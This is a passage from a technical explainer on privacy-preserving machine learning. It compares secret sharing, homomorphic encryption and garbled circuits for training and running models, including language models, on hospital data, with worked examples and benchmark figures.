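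They suggest drawing the noise from a two-sided geometric distribution, in which the probability of k is proportional to e^(−ε|k|). One more or one fewer death then changes the probability of any published count by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 1, one server's noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the sum of both servers' noise has a standard deviation of about 1.9. That error hardly matters in a count of 40,000, but it can hide a real difference between two small hospitals.

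The servers can avoid the double noise by generating a single noise value together. Each contributes a secret random bit, and they compute the XOR of the two bits on shares. The result is a coin flip that neither server knows, as long as at least one of them chose its bit at random. If they add 100 such coin flips and subtract 50, they get bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 5. This takes 100 secure multiplications for each published number, whereas separate noise takes none.

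Filienko and colleagues also use bell-shaped noise for their artificial patient data. One server can finish the computation without secret sharing because further calculation on a differentially private result cannot weaken its privacy guarantee.

Training a model takes more work because the servers have to limit how far each patient's data can move the weights before they know how much noise to add. This generally requires computing the size of each patient's contribution at every step, which takes a square root and a comparison on shares. The servers also lose some of the advantage of matrix triples, which let them compute the total for all patients directly.

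Logistic regression is easier. A patient's contribution is the prediction error multiplied by the patient's measurements, and the error is at most 1 because the prediction and the true answer both lie between 0 and 1. If each hospital scales every record so that its squared measurements add up to at most 1, no contribution can exceed 1. The servers can then add the noise without extra comparisons, but they have to trust the hospitals to scale the records correctly.

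None of this noise helps if the servers collude, because together they can reconstruct the answers without it. The patients' phones could instead add noise to each answer before splitting it into shares, which would protect the answers even if every server colluded. But the noise from all the answers would accumulate in the total. With 10,000 patients and ε equal to 1, the error in the total would have a standard deviation of about 136, compared with 1.9 when the two servers add the noise.

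## How large a model can be trained or run this way?

Servers can train linear models on millions of records that stay secret-shared, and they can run language models with billions of weights. With a short prompt, these language models take seconds per word if the servers are close together, and minutes if they are far apart with a slow connection. Models trained this way are much smaller. The largest training run described below used an image-recognition network with a little over 100 million weights.

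### From small networks to language models, 2017 to 2023

In 2017, Mohassel and Zhang's SecureML, running on two servers, took 29 seconds to train a logistic regression on 60,000 records and nearly six hours to train a neural network with 266 neurons and about 118,000 weights on the same data. Linear models were already practical, as they found their linear regression 1,100 to 1,300 times faster than earlier protocols on 100,000 records of 500 measurements each, and reported that their method could handle millions of records with thousands of measurements each.

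Later systems gained speed by adding a third server, which removes the need for triples, and by using graphics processors (GPUs). *Wildest Dreams* (Khan, Budzys and colleagues, 2024) surveys these systems. Falcon, which uses three servers, was about 4.4 times faster than ABY3. *Adam in Private* trained VGG-16 about 46 times faster than Falcon, partly because its training algorithm needs fewer passes through the data. CryptGPU used GPUs to speed up convolutions, the main multiplications in image networks, by up to 150 times, but activation functions and similar steps by at most 10 times. Piranha trained VGG-16, which has over 100 million weights, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in less than a day and a half.

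Piranha's training time is weak evidence that it can train a usable model. Its code did not use properly random numbers, and so avoided rescaling failures that otherwise cut AlexNet's accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

*PUMA* (2023) ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on three servers using replicated shares. Given a prompt of eight tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the servers took 200 seconds and 1.8 GB of traffic to produce one more. A second token took another 164 seconds, so the "Five Minutes" in the paper's title is enough time for only one token. Each server had a terabyte of memory, and a round trip between servers took only 0.1 milliseconds.

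Looking up the words also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary model uses a token's number to fetch a row from a table, but servers that fetched the row would learn the word. PUMA's servers instead compare the hidden number with every entry in the vocabulary. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so eight tokens take 256,000 comparisons. The user's computer could do the lookup before sharing the data, as in an earlier system, but then the model's owner would have to move that step from the model into the user's software.

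### Language models on two GPUs

*SIGMA*, a two-server system published in 2024, uses function secret sharing on GPUs to reduce the messages needed for comparisons and activation functions. It ran a version of Llama2 with 13 billion weights in 44 seconds and the much smaller GPT-2 in 1.6 seconds. It was 11 to 19 times faster than the best earlier systems that used GPUs and prepared random numbers in advance.

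FuseFSS, which Ma and colleagues published in June 2026, replaces Sigma's separate protocols for each activation function with one general method. It was 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than Sigma on BERT models, which classify text, and on GPT-style models, which generate it. Each server had one current workstation GPU. The table gives results for a 128-token input, with Sigma's figure first in each cell and FuseFSS's second.

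| Model | Time after the keys arrive | Online traffic | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.61 s / 1.15 s | 1.06 GB / 0.89 GB | 18.1 GB / 13.7 GB |
| BERT-large | 4.03 s / 3.00 s | 2.83 GB / 2.38 GB | 48.8 GB / 37.1 GB |
| GPT-2 | 1.42 s / 1.07 s | 0.89 GB / 0.78 GB | 15.3 GB / 11.9 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 6.33 s / 5.12 s | 4.33 GB / 3.92 GB | 81.8 GB / 65.7 GB |

Across all the models in this comparison, FuseFSS sent 9 to 16% less traffic, and its keys were 20 to 24% smaller. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary model on all 13 tests.

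FuseFSS gives smaller speedups on larger models. With 64 tokens of input, LLaMA-7B took 8.9 seconds instead of 10.9, a speedup of 1.22, and with 16 tokens the speedup was only 1.09. FuseFSS speeds up activation functions, normalisation and rescaling, but not matrix multiplication, which probably takes a larger share of the time in larger models.

These figures assume that the model's weights are public, so the servers can do the matrix multiplications without exchanging messages. They also assume that both servers are semi-honest and don't collude. A dealer, whom Ma and colleagues describe as conceptual, supplies the keys, so the times exclude whatever two servers would need to make the keys without one. A hospital using a company's secret model could still use FuseFSS for the activation functions, but the servers would also have to multiply by secret weights.

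Larger models can be run if the weights don't need to be kept secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) has the user's device take part in the computation, and reports speeds about 11 to 14 times those of Sigma. Each server does no more work than it would to run the model without protection. A user can run Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, by storing 179 MB on the device instead of the full 140 GB model. The user can check the answer against information that the model's owner publishes with the weights, so the design tolerates malicious servers as long as the two don't collude.

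### How long the servers wait for each other

Ma and colleagues measured 1.15 seconds for BERT-base with almost no network delay. Only 0.13 seconds of that went on communication, which implies a connection of nearly 14 GB per second. Independent operators in different cities won't have one. To estimate the time on an ordinary network, Ma and colleagues use the formula

time = computing + 2 × traffic ÷ bandwidth + rounds × round-trip time.

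The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. A connection that carries both at full speed at the same time would halve that term.

BERT-base is projected to take 9.94 seconds over a wide-area network with 400 MB per second of bandwidth and 4-millisecond round trips. Computation takes 1.02 seconds, and moving 0.89 GB in each direction takes 4.46 seconds in total. The remaining 4.46 seconds is spent waiting for round trips, which implies about 1,116 rounds. The same calculation gives about 2,232 rounds for BERT-large. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24, so both need about 93 rounds per layer.

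Once the number of rounds is known, the formula also gives the time on other networks. The last row uses the slower wide-area network that Zhang and colleagues simulated for their packed-sharing tests, which had a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second and a round-trip time of 40 milliseconds.

| Network | Computing | Moving data | Waiting for rounds | Total for BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: 1 GB/s, 0.5 ms | 1.0 s | 1.8 s | 0.6 s | 3.4 s |
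| Fast wide-area: 400 MB/s, 4 ms | 1.0 s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 9.9 s |
| Slow wide-area: 12.5 MB/s, 40 ms | 1.0 s | 142.6 s | 44.6 s | 188.2 s |

The same two GPUs therefore take between about one second and more than three minutes, depending on the connection. Even the fast wide-area network covers only a limited distance, since light takes 4 milliseconds to travel 400 kilometres through optical fibre and back. With a round trip of 275 milliseconds, the longest tested for the four-server system Tetrad, the servers would wait more than five minutes for the communication rounds alone, regardless of bandwidth.

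A faster GPU can save at most one second in any row of the table. Most of any larger speedup would have to come from sending less data on the slow network and from using fewer rounds between continents.

Softmax and GELU use many of the communication rounds. In most systems, finding the largest score for softmax takes more stages of comparison as the input grows. *SHAFT* (Kei and Chow, 2025) replaces this with a softmax that uses the same number of rounds for any input length. Finding the largest score is now a bottleneck for FuseFSS, taking 77 of the 160 milliseconds that BERT-base spends on softmax.

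### Key material

The keys are many times larger than the online traffic. BERT-base uses 13.7 GB of keys for one input, about 15 times the 0.89 GB that each server sends during the computation, and the keys cannot be reused. For LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, the keys take up 134 GB, more than fits in the GPU's memory, so the servers keep them in main memory and feed them to the GPU as needed.

A dealer with a GPU can generate the keys in 1.1 seconds for BERT-base and 5.1 seconds for LLaMA-7B with 64 tokens, but delivering them takes longer. At 1 GB per second, the LLaMA keys take more than two minutes to arrive, while the computation itself takes 8.9 seconds. At 100 megabits per second, the keys take about three hours to arrive.

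A clinic that classifies a few dozen notes a day could receive its keys overnight. A service that handles 1,000 inputs a day with BERT-base would need 13.7 terabytes of new keys every day. The servers would have to store these keys securely until use, because a key that leaks from one server to the other exposes the numbers it protects.

### Longer inputs

Running time and communication grow faster than the length of the input. With FuseFSS, running BERT-base on 128 tokens took 1.15 seconds and required 0.89 GB of communication. An input four times as long, 512 tokens, took 4.6 times as long (5.32 seconds) and required about seven times as much communication (6.33 GB).

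The cause is attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. It calculates a score for every pair of tokens and applies softmax to the scores. BERT-base does this 12 times in each of its 12 layers, producing about 2.4 million scores for 128 tokens and 37.7 million for 512. Softmax is a small part of the work in an ordinary computation, but on shares the servers must compare and multiply hidden numbers for every score.

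Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, report that the longest inputs run by earlier systems were 128 tokens for SHAFT, 256 for PUMA and 1,024 for Sigma. A hospital discharge letter could exceed the first two limits. Zhu and colleagues replaced attention with a layer whose computation grows in proportion to input length, and combined homomorphic encryption with secret sharing. Their model processed 2,048 tokens in 77 minutes on one GPU.

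Another approach is to discard unimportant tokens partway through the computation. *SecDTD* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a two-party system that uses homomorphic encryption for much of the matrix multiplication and secret sharing for the rest. Ordinary programs drop tokens after softmax, because the layers that follow account for 73% of the work. In the protected version those layers account for only 34%, so dropping tokens that late saves little. *SecDTD* drops them before softmax, which made BERT-base up to 4.47 times faster without loss of accuracy.

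Dropping tokens can leak information. If the servers kept every token above a fixed score, the number kept would depend on the text and would always be the same for the same text, so someone who saw the number could use it as a fingerprint. SecDTD therefore always drops half of the tokens, so the servers must find the median score without revealing any of the scores. Sorting 256 scores on shares takes 13,824 operations. Cai and colleagues found the median up to 16.9 times faster by searching for it without fully sorting the scores.

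Zhao and Fang (2026), in *Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference*, also attribute most of the delay to activation functions and similar steps. Their method focuses on outliers, the few values in a language model that are far larger than the rest. With additive shares, it nearly doubled the speed of Llama2-7B and GPT-2 on 512-token inputs.

### Generating more than one word

The times above are for a single pass through the model, which generates one token of text. If the servers reran FuseFSS on LLaMA-7B for every token of a 100-token answer to a 64-token prompt, they would need at least 15 minutes and more than 13 terabytes of keys.

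Ordinary programs avoid most of this work by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens (the KV cache) and processing only the newest one. *CryptoGen* (2026) points out that earlier systems based on homomorphic encryption had no efficient way to reuse and update such a cache. Its design keeps the cache encrypted, and total time grows nearly in proportion to the length of the text.

A cache reduces the computation and traffic for each token, but not the number of rounds. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers. If each layer needs 93 rounds, as in BERT, one token takes about 3,000 rounds. With a delay of 40 milliseconds per round, the servers wait about two minutes for each token.

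The servers can check several tokens in the same rounds, since they can send all the messages for one step together. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) uses this to speed up text generation. The user's computer runs a small public model to guess the next few tokens, and the private model checks all the guesses at once and accepts those before the first one it rejects. If the small model guesses eight tokens and the private model accepts five, the user gets five tokens for roughly the delay of one. In tests with the language models Vicuna-7B and FLAN-T5-XL, this was 2.1 to 6.0 times faster than generating one token at a time. The gain depends on how closely the public model's output matches the private model's, so it should be smaller for a specialised medical model that no public model resembles.

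### More servers

The systems described so far use two to four servers. With more servers, the main concern is how the traffic grows. Zhang and colleagues ran VGG-16 on shares held by 11 to 63 servers, using both their packed version of Shamir sharing and the 2024 protocol by Liu, Xie and Yu, which puts one secret on each polynomial. One step in the 2024 protocol leaked private information, so they first had to replace it with a slower one.

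In both protocols, the servers multiply their shares, mask the products with random numbers, and send them to one server. That server reconstructs the masked products, splits them into new shares and sends these back. This keeps the average traffic per server nearly constant as servers are added, but the central server has to exchange data with all the others. With the older protocol, going from 11 to 21 servers raised the average from 3.1 GB to 3.2 GB per server but doubled the time for one prediction on the slow wide-area network.

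| Servers | Can collude and learn nothing | Secrets per curve | Packed: traffic per server | Packed: time | Older protocol: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 2.3 GB | 787 s | 604 s |
| 21 | 7 | 4 | 1.3 GB | 1,045 s | 1,269 s |
| 31 | 12 | 4 | 1.3 GB | 1,528 s | Out of memory |
| 63 | 20 | 12 | 0.7 GB | 2,269 s | Out of memory |

Packing made the 11-server system slower, because the extra computing outweighed the reduction in traffic, but it made the 21-server system faster. On a local network, the two protocols took about the same time with 11 and 21 servers, and the 63-server system took only 139 seconds. Zhang and colleagues ran all the servers on 11 machines, so the larger groups had to share processors and memory. The older protocol might have finished if each server had had its own machine.

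With ordinary Shamir sharing, 63 servers could tolerate 31 colluding ones, whereas the packed version in the table tolerates 20. Packing 29 secrets per curve reduces traffic slightly further, to 0.55 GB per server, but then any four servers together may learn something about the data.

Packing suits activation functions better than matrix multiplication. ReLU treats every number separately, so the servers can process all the secrets on a curve at once. A matrix product requires adding up numbers that lie on the same curve, which takes extra work. *Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) therefore uses ordinary Shamir sharing for the matrix products and packed sharing for the rest, and its protocols include the conversions between the two. They sent 3.6 to 6.1 times less data than the same 2024 protocol and were 1.5 to 4.3 times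 faster on a wide-area network. Zhang and colleagues' best total speedup was 1.8, but the two sets of tests may have used different networks, thresholds and numbers of servers.

All of these many-server results assume semi-honest servers. Lv and colleagues built SMASH, a system for language models that is secure against malicious servers. Its number of online communication rounds doesn't grow with the size of the computation, which matters most when the servers are far apart. SMASH sent up to 103 times less data than earlier systems with similar protection.

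### Training, and whether the published results hold up

Training takes many more passes through the model than prediction. With Tetrad's servers on different continents, one VGG-16 training step on 128 images takes 182 seconds. At that rate, one pass through 50,000 images would take about 20 hours and more than 11 terabytes of traffic, and training usually takes many passes through the data.

With current methods, key material would be an even bigger obstacle for language models. Suppose two servers used FuseFSS to adapt BERT-base to a hospital's notes, making three passes over 100,000 notes of 128 tokens each. The predictions alone would take four days and use 4.1 petabytes of keys. The servers would also have to compute the weight updates and multiply by weights that are no longer public. Training on shares is realistic today for linear models and small networks. It is also possible, with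 considerable resources, for image networks such as VGG-16, which is about a fiftieth the size of LLaMA-7B.

Outsiders have struggled to confirm even the smaller training results. Khan and colleagues tried to reproduce 23 methods based on homomorphic encryption or MPC and succeeded with four. None of the homomorphic systems had public code, and only eight of the 15 MPC systems did. The team also had no GPUs, so it couldn't test CryptGPU, and it ran all the servers locally, without a real network between them. The 19 failures therefore don't necessarily mean that the published results were wrong.

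The four systems they did run gave mixed results:

- For SecureML, they found only an outsider's code, which covered linear regression but not logistic regression or neural networks. It reached an accuracy of 92.98%.
- SecureNN, a three-server system, trained LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, for one pass through the data in 137 seconds with 21 GB of traffic.
- Falcon's code reported no accuracy. It put the total traffic for LeNet at 1.8 GB, although a single server had sent 3.3 GB. Khan and colleagues estimate the true total at about 10 GB. They reported the problem, but nobody seemed to be maintaining the code any more.
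- AriaNN, which uses function secret sharing, came within 0.4 percentage points of its published accuracy on two small networks. On LeNet it reached 89.36% instead of 99.2%.

The LeNet gap means about 13 times as many misread digits. Khan and colleagues attribute AriaNN's longer training times to their weaker machines, but a slow machine doesn't make a model less accurate if it completes the same training. Falcon's error could also distort later comparisons, because several later systems reported their speed and traffic relative to Falcon.

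Newer systems for language models have had similar problems. Kei and Chow posted a revised SHAFT paper with corrected measurements in December 2025 and said the conclusions were unchanged. When Ma and colleagues tried to run SHAFT on GPT-2, its software didn't work with their GPU, so they compared FuseFSS only with Sigma.

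## How does it compare with homomorphic encryption and garbled circuits?

A hospital that can't find separate operators it trusts not to collude has three main alternatives. With homomorphic encryption, it needs only one server, which computes on data it can't decrypt. With a garbled circuit, the hospital and the model's owner can compute together without an outside server. With protected hardware, a chip decrypts the data only inside an isolated region.

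### How a server computes on encrypted numbers

Suppose a hospital wants a cloud server to add 3 and 4 without reading either number. It works modulo 1,000 and multiplies each number by 100, which leaves room for a small error. Its secret key is 37. To encrypt 3, it picks a random number, 512, and a small random error, 4, and calculates

512 × 37 + 300 + 4 = 19,248, which is 248 modulo 1,000.

The ciphertext is the pair (512, 248). To decrypt it, the hospital calculates 248 − 512 × 37, which is 304 modulo 1,000. It rounds this to 300, which stands for 3. To encrypt 4, the hospital picks 269 and an error of −7, which gives the ciphertext (269, 346).

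The server adds the two pairs and gets (781, 594). The hospital calculates 594 − 781 × 37, which is 697, and rounds to 700, which stands for 7.

Without the errors, an attacker who knew the numbers encrypted in a few ciphertexts could find the key by solving exact equations. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the equations with errors if the key is long enough. Anyone could try all 1,000 possible keys in this example, but a real key contains hundreds or thousands of secret numbers.

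Cryptographers call the error noise, and it grows with every operation. If the server multiplies (512, 248) by a public weight of 13, the noise grows from 4 to 52. The answer should be 39, or 9 modulo 10, but the hospital decrypts 952 and rounds it to 1,000, which stands for 0. A larger modulus leaves more room for noise but makes ciphertexts bigger and calculations slower.

Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work, because the product contains the square of the key. The hospital has to give the server an encrypted copy of that square, which the server uses to turn the product back into an ordinary pair. This step, key switching, is one of the slowest operations in homomorphic encryption.

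The hospital could remove the noise by decrypting a result and encrypting it again, but then it would have to stay online. Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that the server can do this alone, in a step called bootstrapping. The hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of the key. The server then carries out the decryption formula, including the rounding, on the encrypted key, without ever seeing 37 or 3. The rounding removes the old noise, and the output is a new encryption of 3 whose only noise comes from the bootstrapping.

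### Approximate numbers or look-up tables

Two families of schemes handle this problem differently. CKKS, the scheme most used for machine learning, treats the noise as a small inaccuracy in the answer, so it would read 304 as 3.04. One ciphertext holds a list of numbers, and the server can add or multiply two lists in one operation. It can also rotate a list, which it needs to do to compute weighted sums. If a ciphertext holds the products 6, 1, 4 and 2, the server rotates the list by two places and adds, which gives 10, 3, 10 and 3. It then rotates the result by one place and adds again, which gives 13 in every position. A sum of 784 products takes ten rotations.

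Each CKKS ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels, and each multiplication uses one. Calculating x⁸ by squaring three times takes three levels. When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, say that bootstrapping often takes more time than anything else in a language model, because the calculation has so many sequential steps. The server must also replace softmax and other activation functions with polynomials, and more accurate polynomials use more levels.

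TFHE, the main scheme of the look-up family, bootstraps in milliseconds or less and can apply a function at the same time by using a table of its values. For example, if the digits 0 to 4 stand for themselves and 5 to 9 stand for −5 to −1, the table for ReLU has the entries 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Bootstrapping replaces the encrypted number with a new encryption of its table entry. Any function of one number takes about the same time, but the table needs an entry for every possible value, so the numbers must be short. TFHE also puts only one number in each ciphertext, which Zeng and colleagues consider much less efficient than packing a list of numbers into one ciphertext.

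Packing helps most when there are many inputs. CryptoNets, an early system from 2016, took 250 seconds to classify 4,096 images of handwritten digits at once, or 0.06 seconds per image. Classifying a single image would also have taken 250 seconds.

### How a garbled gate works

Andrew Yao proposed garbled circuits in the 1980s. Two parties write their calculation as a circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, encrypts the circuit, and the other, the evaluator, computes the result from the encrypted circuit.

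Suppose a hospital and an insurer want to know whether a patient is on both of their lists, which takes a single AND gate. The hospital is the garbler. It picks two random labels for each wire, one that stands for 0 and one that stands for 1:

- For its own bit, 4821 stands for 0 and 1370 for 1.
- For the insurer's bit, 9056 stands for 0 and 2648 for 1.
- For the output, 7713 stands for 0 and 3094 for 1.

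It then encrypts the right output label for each combination of inputs, using the two input labels as keys.

| Hospital's bit | Insurer's bit | Output bit | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7713, locked with 4821 and 9056 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 7713, locked with 4821 and 2648 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 7713, locked with 1370 and 9056 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3094, locked with 1370 and 2648 |

The hospital shuffles the four encrypted rows and sends them without the other columns. If the patient is on its list, it also sends 1370. The insurer gets the label for its own bit, 2648, by oblivious transfer, so the hospital doesn't learn which label the insurer took. With 1370 and 2648, the insurer can open only one row, which contains 3094. (Each label also carries a pointer to the right row, so the insurer doesn't have to try them all.)

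In a larger circuit, the insurer wouldn't know what 3094 stands for and would use it as a key for the next gate. The hospital reveals what the labels mean only for the final output. The two parties can use each garbled circuit only once, because an insurer that had both 9056 and 2648 could open two rows and work out the hospital's bit.

Later improvements made the circuits smaller. The garbler can choose labels so that the XOR of the two labels on a wire is the same secret value for every wire. The evaluator then computes an XOR gate by taking the XOR of the two labels it holds, so the gate needs no encrypted rows. In 2015 Samee Zahur, Mike Rosulek and David Evans reduced an AND gate to two rows, or 32 bytes with 128-bit labels.

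Comparing two 64-bit numbers in a garbled circuit takes 64 AND gates, or about 2 kilobytes of communication. Multiplying them by long multiplication takes about 4,000 AND gates, or 128 kilobytes, whereas multiplying with a secret-sharing triple takes 16 bytes per server. Garbled circuits therefore suit comparisons far better than matrix products.

A malicious garbler could send a circuit that computes a different function from the agreed one. In the standard defence, cut-and-choose, the garbler prepares many copies of the circuit, and the evaluator picks some at random to be opened and uses the rest. De Viti and colleagues' *SoK* reports that this takes 40 circuits or more to keep the chance of undetected cheating to at most about one in a trillion. Each run needs fewer circuits if the parties evaluate the same function many times.

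### What each method relies on

| | Secret sharing between servers | Homomorphic encryption | Garbled circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | No more than t servers pool their shares | The key stays secret and the equations with errors stay hard to solve | The encryption and oblivious transfer are secure |
| Machines that compute | Two or more, under separate control | One | Two |
| Traffic | Grows with the number of multiplications and comparisons | Encrypted inputs and outputs, plus keys sent once | Grows with the number of AND gates |
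| Rounds of messages | Grow with the number of steps in sequence | One | A small fixed number |
| Computing | Light | Very heavy | Moderate |
| If the assumption fails | The colluding servers read all the data | Anyone who kept the ciphertexts can read them | The evaluator can read the garbler's input |

The table describes the basic versions, and variants have different trade-offs. Function secret sharing, for example, reduces the traffic and rounds of secret sharing but needs large keys in advance.

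A break in homomorphic encryption would also expose old data. If the scheme were broken in 2040, a cloud company that had kept a hospital's ciphertexts from 2026 could read them without anyone's help. One server's additive shares would still be unreadable on their own.

When several hospitals pool their data, homomorphic encryption still requires some assumption of non-collusion, because somebody has to hold the key. If one hospital holds it and obtains the others' ciphertexts, it can read their patients' records. With threshold homomorphic encryption, the hospitals split the key into shares and decrypt the result together. The records are then safe unless enough of the hospitals collude. The hospitals may find it easier to rely on each other than on outside companies.

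A malicious server is a more serious problem. Taubert, Skuta and Lorünser (2026), in *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning*, note that homomorphic encryption alone is secure only against semi-honest servers. In the earlier example, the server could add 45 to the 248 in its ciphertext and the decrypted answer would still be 3, but adding 46 would change it to 4. A server that finds out when the answer changes, perhaps because the hospital complains, can tell that the noise was exactly 4. It then has an exact equation for the key and can repeat the attack to collect more.

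With CKKS, the decrypted number itself contains the noise. If the hospital tells the server that it got 3.04, the server again has an exact equation. The hospital can prevent this by adding extra noise to any result before passing it on.

### One secret-sharing program against one homomorphic one

Taubert and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology ran the same tasks on two open-source programs. SecretFlow-SPU uses secret sharing with 64-bit fixed-point numbers, and Zama's Concrete-ML uses TFHE. The table gives times in seconds.

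| Task | Secret sharing | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two 10 × 10 matrices | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Multiply two 100 × 100 matrices | 0.078 | 2.79 |
| ReLU on 8 values | 0.048 | 2.54 |
| ReLU on 32 values | 0.048 | 8.10 |
| GELU on 32 values | 0.065 | 8.11 |
| Linear regression, 10 features | 0.079 | 0.0046 |
| Linear regression, 500 features | 0.079 | 0.078 |

The secret-sharing times hardly depend on the size of the task. Multiplying 100 × 100 matrices takes a thousand times as many multiplications as 10 × 10, but only a third more time. Most of each measured time is therefore probably fixed overhead from starting the job and passing messages. For homomorphic encryption, the time grows with the amount of computation, and ReLU and GELU take equally long because each needs one table look-up per value.

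This also explains why homomorphic encryption was 17 times faster than secret sharing for linear regression with 10 features but only about as fast with 500. If the trend continued, homomorphic encryption would take about 0.12 seconds for the 784 features in the SecureML example, and secret sharing would be faster. The paper's conclusion that homomorphic encryption is better for regressions holds only for small ones, at least on this equipment.

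Network delay favors homomorphic encryption over secret sharing. Taubert and colleagues don't specify the network, the number of servers or the protocol, but they refer to "localhost settings", which suggests that all the servers ran on one machine. If the servers were in different cities with round trips of 40 milliseconds, two rounds of messages would double the regression's running time. Homomorphic encryption would need only one round trip to send the input and return the result.

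The two programs also worked at different precision. Concrete-ML used 8-bit numbers for the regressions and 6-bit numbers, which have only 64 possible values, for the neural networks, because its compiler failed at higher precision. Taubert and colleagues measured speed but not accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rounding would reduce a real model's accuracy.

All the tests ran on ordinary processors with 15 cores. Zama reports that graphics processors make its calculations about ten times faster. That would cut ReLU on 32 values to about 0.8 seconds, still 17 times slower than secret sharing. The paper's abstract suggests that homomorphic encryption may be faster for simple networks on graphics processors, but the paper includes no measurements of its own to support this.

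The gap was widest for image recognition. Secret sharing could handle images of 112 × 112 pixels, but homomorphic encryption took so long that Taubert and colleagues switched to images of at most 32 × 32, and some of those still took more than three hours. Deeper networks output only zeros on these small images, so their running times were meaningless. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, took from 5 to more than 20 seconds under homomorphic encryption. Taubert and colleagues ran out of time to build a secret-sharing version of it.

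These results provide little evidence about CKKS, which the benchmark leaves out. In an earlier study that Taubert and colleagues cite, CKKS was faster than TFHE on all four types of model, but CKKS ran in the cloud and TFHE on a small device. CKKS would probably have narrowed the gap for matrix products, since it packs many numbers into each ciphertext.

### Twenty-five protocols on four tasks

De Viti and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems compared 25 protocols within one program, MP-SPDZ, which avoids some of the problems of comparing separately written software. Their tests involved comparing arrays of numbers, sorting an array, adding up products and multiplying matrices, mostly with three servers on local links of up to 20 gigabits per second. They used one processor core per machine, stopped any run that reached ten minutes, and counted both the preparation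 and online phases.

Among protocols that assume semi-honest servers and an honest majority, a garbled circuit was fastest at comparing 1,024 pairs of numbers, but it sent by far the most data because the software represents each bit as a 128-bit label. Replicated sharing modulo a power of two sent the least data. It was fastest at sorting, which mixes comparisons with arithmetic, and its lead over garbled circuits grew on sums of products and matrix multiplication.

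The garbled circuit ran on only two machines, since the protocol supports only two parties. A third organisation would add nothing to its security.

De Viti and colleagues compared a garbled circuit with a three-server protocol that withstands a malicious server, using 256-bit and 512-bit numbers. The garbled circuit was faster on fast links, but the three-server protocol was faster on slow links, even though it offers more protection.

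None of these tests added a delay between the machines. A delay would favour garbled circuits because they need few rounds. On the slow wide-area network from the language-model examples (12.5 MB per second, 40-millisecond round trips), the circuits for 1,000 comparisons take about 0.16 seconds to send, while a secret-sharing protocol with ten rounds would spend 0.4 seconds on round trips. For a million comparisons, the circuits take almost three minutes to send, while the ten rounds still take 0.4 seconds. Zhou and colleagues' improved three-server method, with 88 bytes of traffic per ReLU, would need about another seven seconds to send its data.

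Homomorphic encryption did well as a supporting technique. Among semi-honest protocols that tolerate collusion by all but one server, Hemi and Temi were the fastest at comparisons and sums of products. Both use homomorphic encryption in the preparation phase and then compute on additive shares.

The results for malicious servers depended on how many the protocol had to withstand:

- With an honest majority, replicated sharing modulo a power of two, with authentication codes, was fastest or nearly fastest on all four tasks. Some protocols that work on single bits sent less data when sorting but took about 35 times as long.
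- A variant that checks its multiplication triples after the calculation kept up on comparisons but fell well behind on matrix products, because the checking grows with the number of multiplications.
- If all but one server may be malicious, no protocol won everywhere. A protocol that works on single bits led on comparisons and sorting, SPDZ2k and MASCOT on sums of products, and LowGear on matrix products.

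De Viti and colleagues used smaller inputs for the protocols in the last group, such as 1,024 products instead of 65,536, so that group's times aren't directly comparable with the others.

De Viti and colleagues also ran four honest-majority protocols with three to eight servers, and all of them slowed down as servers were added. A Shamir protocol with authentication codes slowed much more than plain Shamir sharing, because the codes require extra messages between every pair of servers. They recommend using the smallest group of servers that meets the security requirements.

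The study covers only protocols in MP-SPDZ, so it leaves out much of the recent work on machine learning. It did not test function secret sharing, use graphics processors, or run a complete neural network.

### Language models on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption seems attractive for language models because it avoids the rounds of communication between secret-sharing servers, which can add minutes per token when the servers are far apart. The user can send an encrypted prompt, receive encrypted scores for the next token, decrypt them and choose a token. This takes one round trip per token, but the user learns more about the model from the scores than from the chosen token alone.

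The obstacle for homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation. In their 2026 tutorial, Lim and colleagues judge existing systems far from practical deployment. They describe three systems, Thor, Tricycle and Powerformer, that run the whole model on ciphertexts. Researchers in this area assume that the user's device turns the words into lists of numbers before encryption, so the server doesn't need the hidden look-ups that slowed PUMA.

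### Combining the techniques

Many systems for two parties use homomorphic encryption for matrix products and another method for activation functions. Suppose a hospital has a measurement of 12 and a company has a secret weight of 5:

1. They multiply the numbers as two servers do when they make triples. The hospital encrypts 12, the company multiplies the ciphertext by 5 and subtracts a random 23, and the hospital decrypts 37. The 37 and the 23 are additive shares of 60.
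2. The two run a small garbled circuit, or a protocol based on oblivious transfer, that applies ReLU to the shares and gives each of them a new share.
3. For the next layer, the hospital encrypts its new share, and the company adds its own share to the ciphertext before multiplying.

The hospital decrypts after every matrix product, which removes the noise, so the company never has to bootstrap. Neither side needs an outside server that it trusts not to collude. However, the hospital has to stay online, and the traffic can be very heavy. Zeng and colleagues report that CrypTFlow2, a two-party system based on oblivious transfer, sent 371 GB to classify one photograph with ResNet-50.

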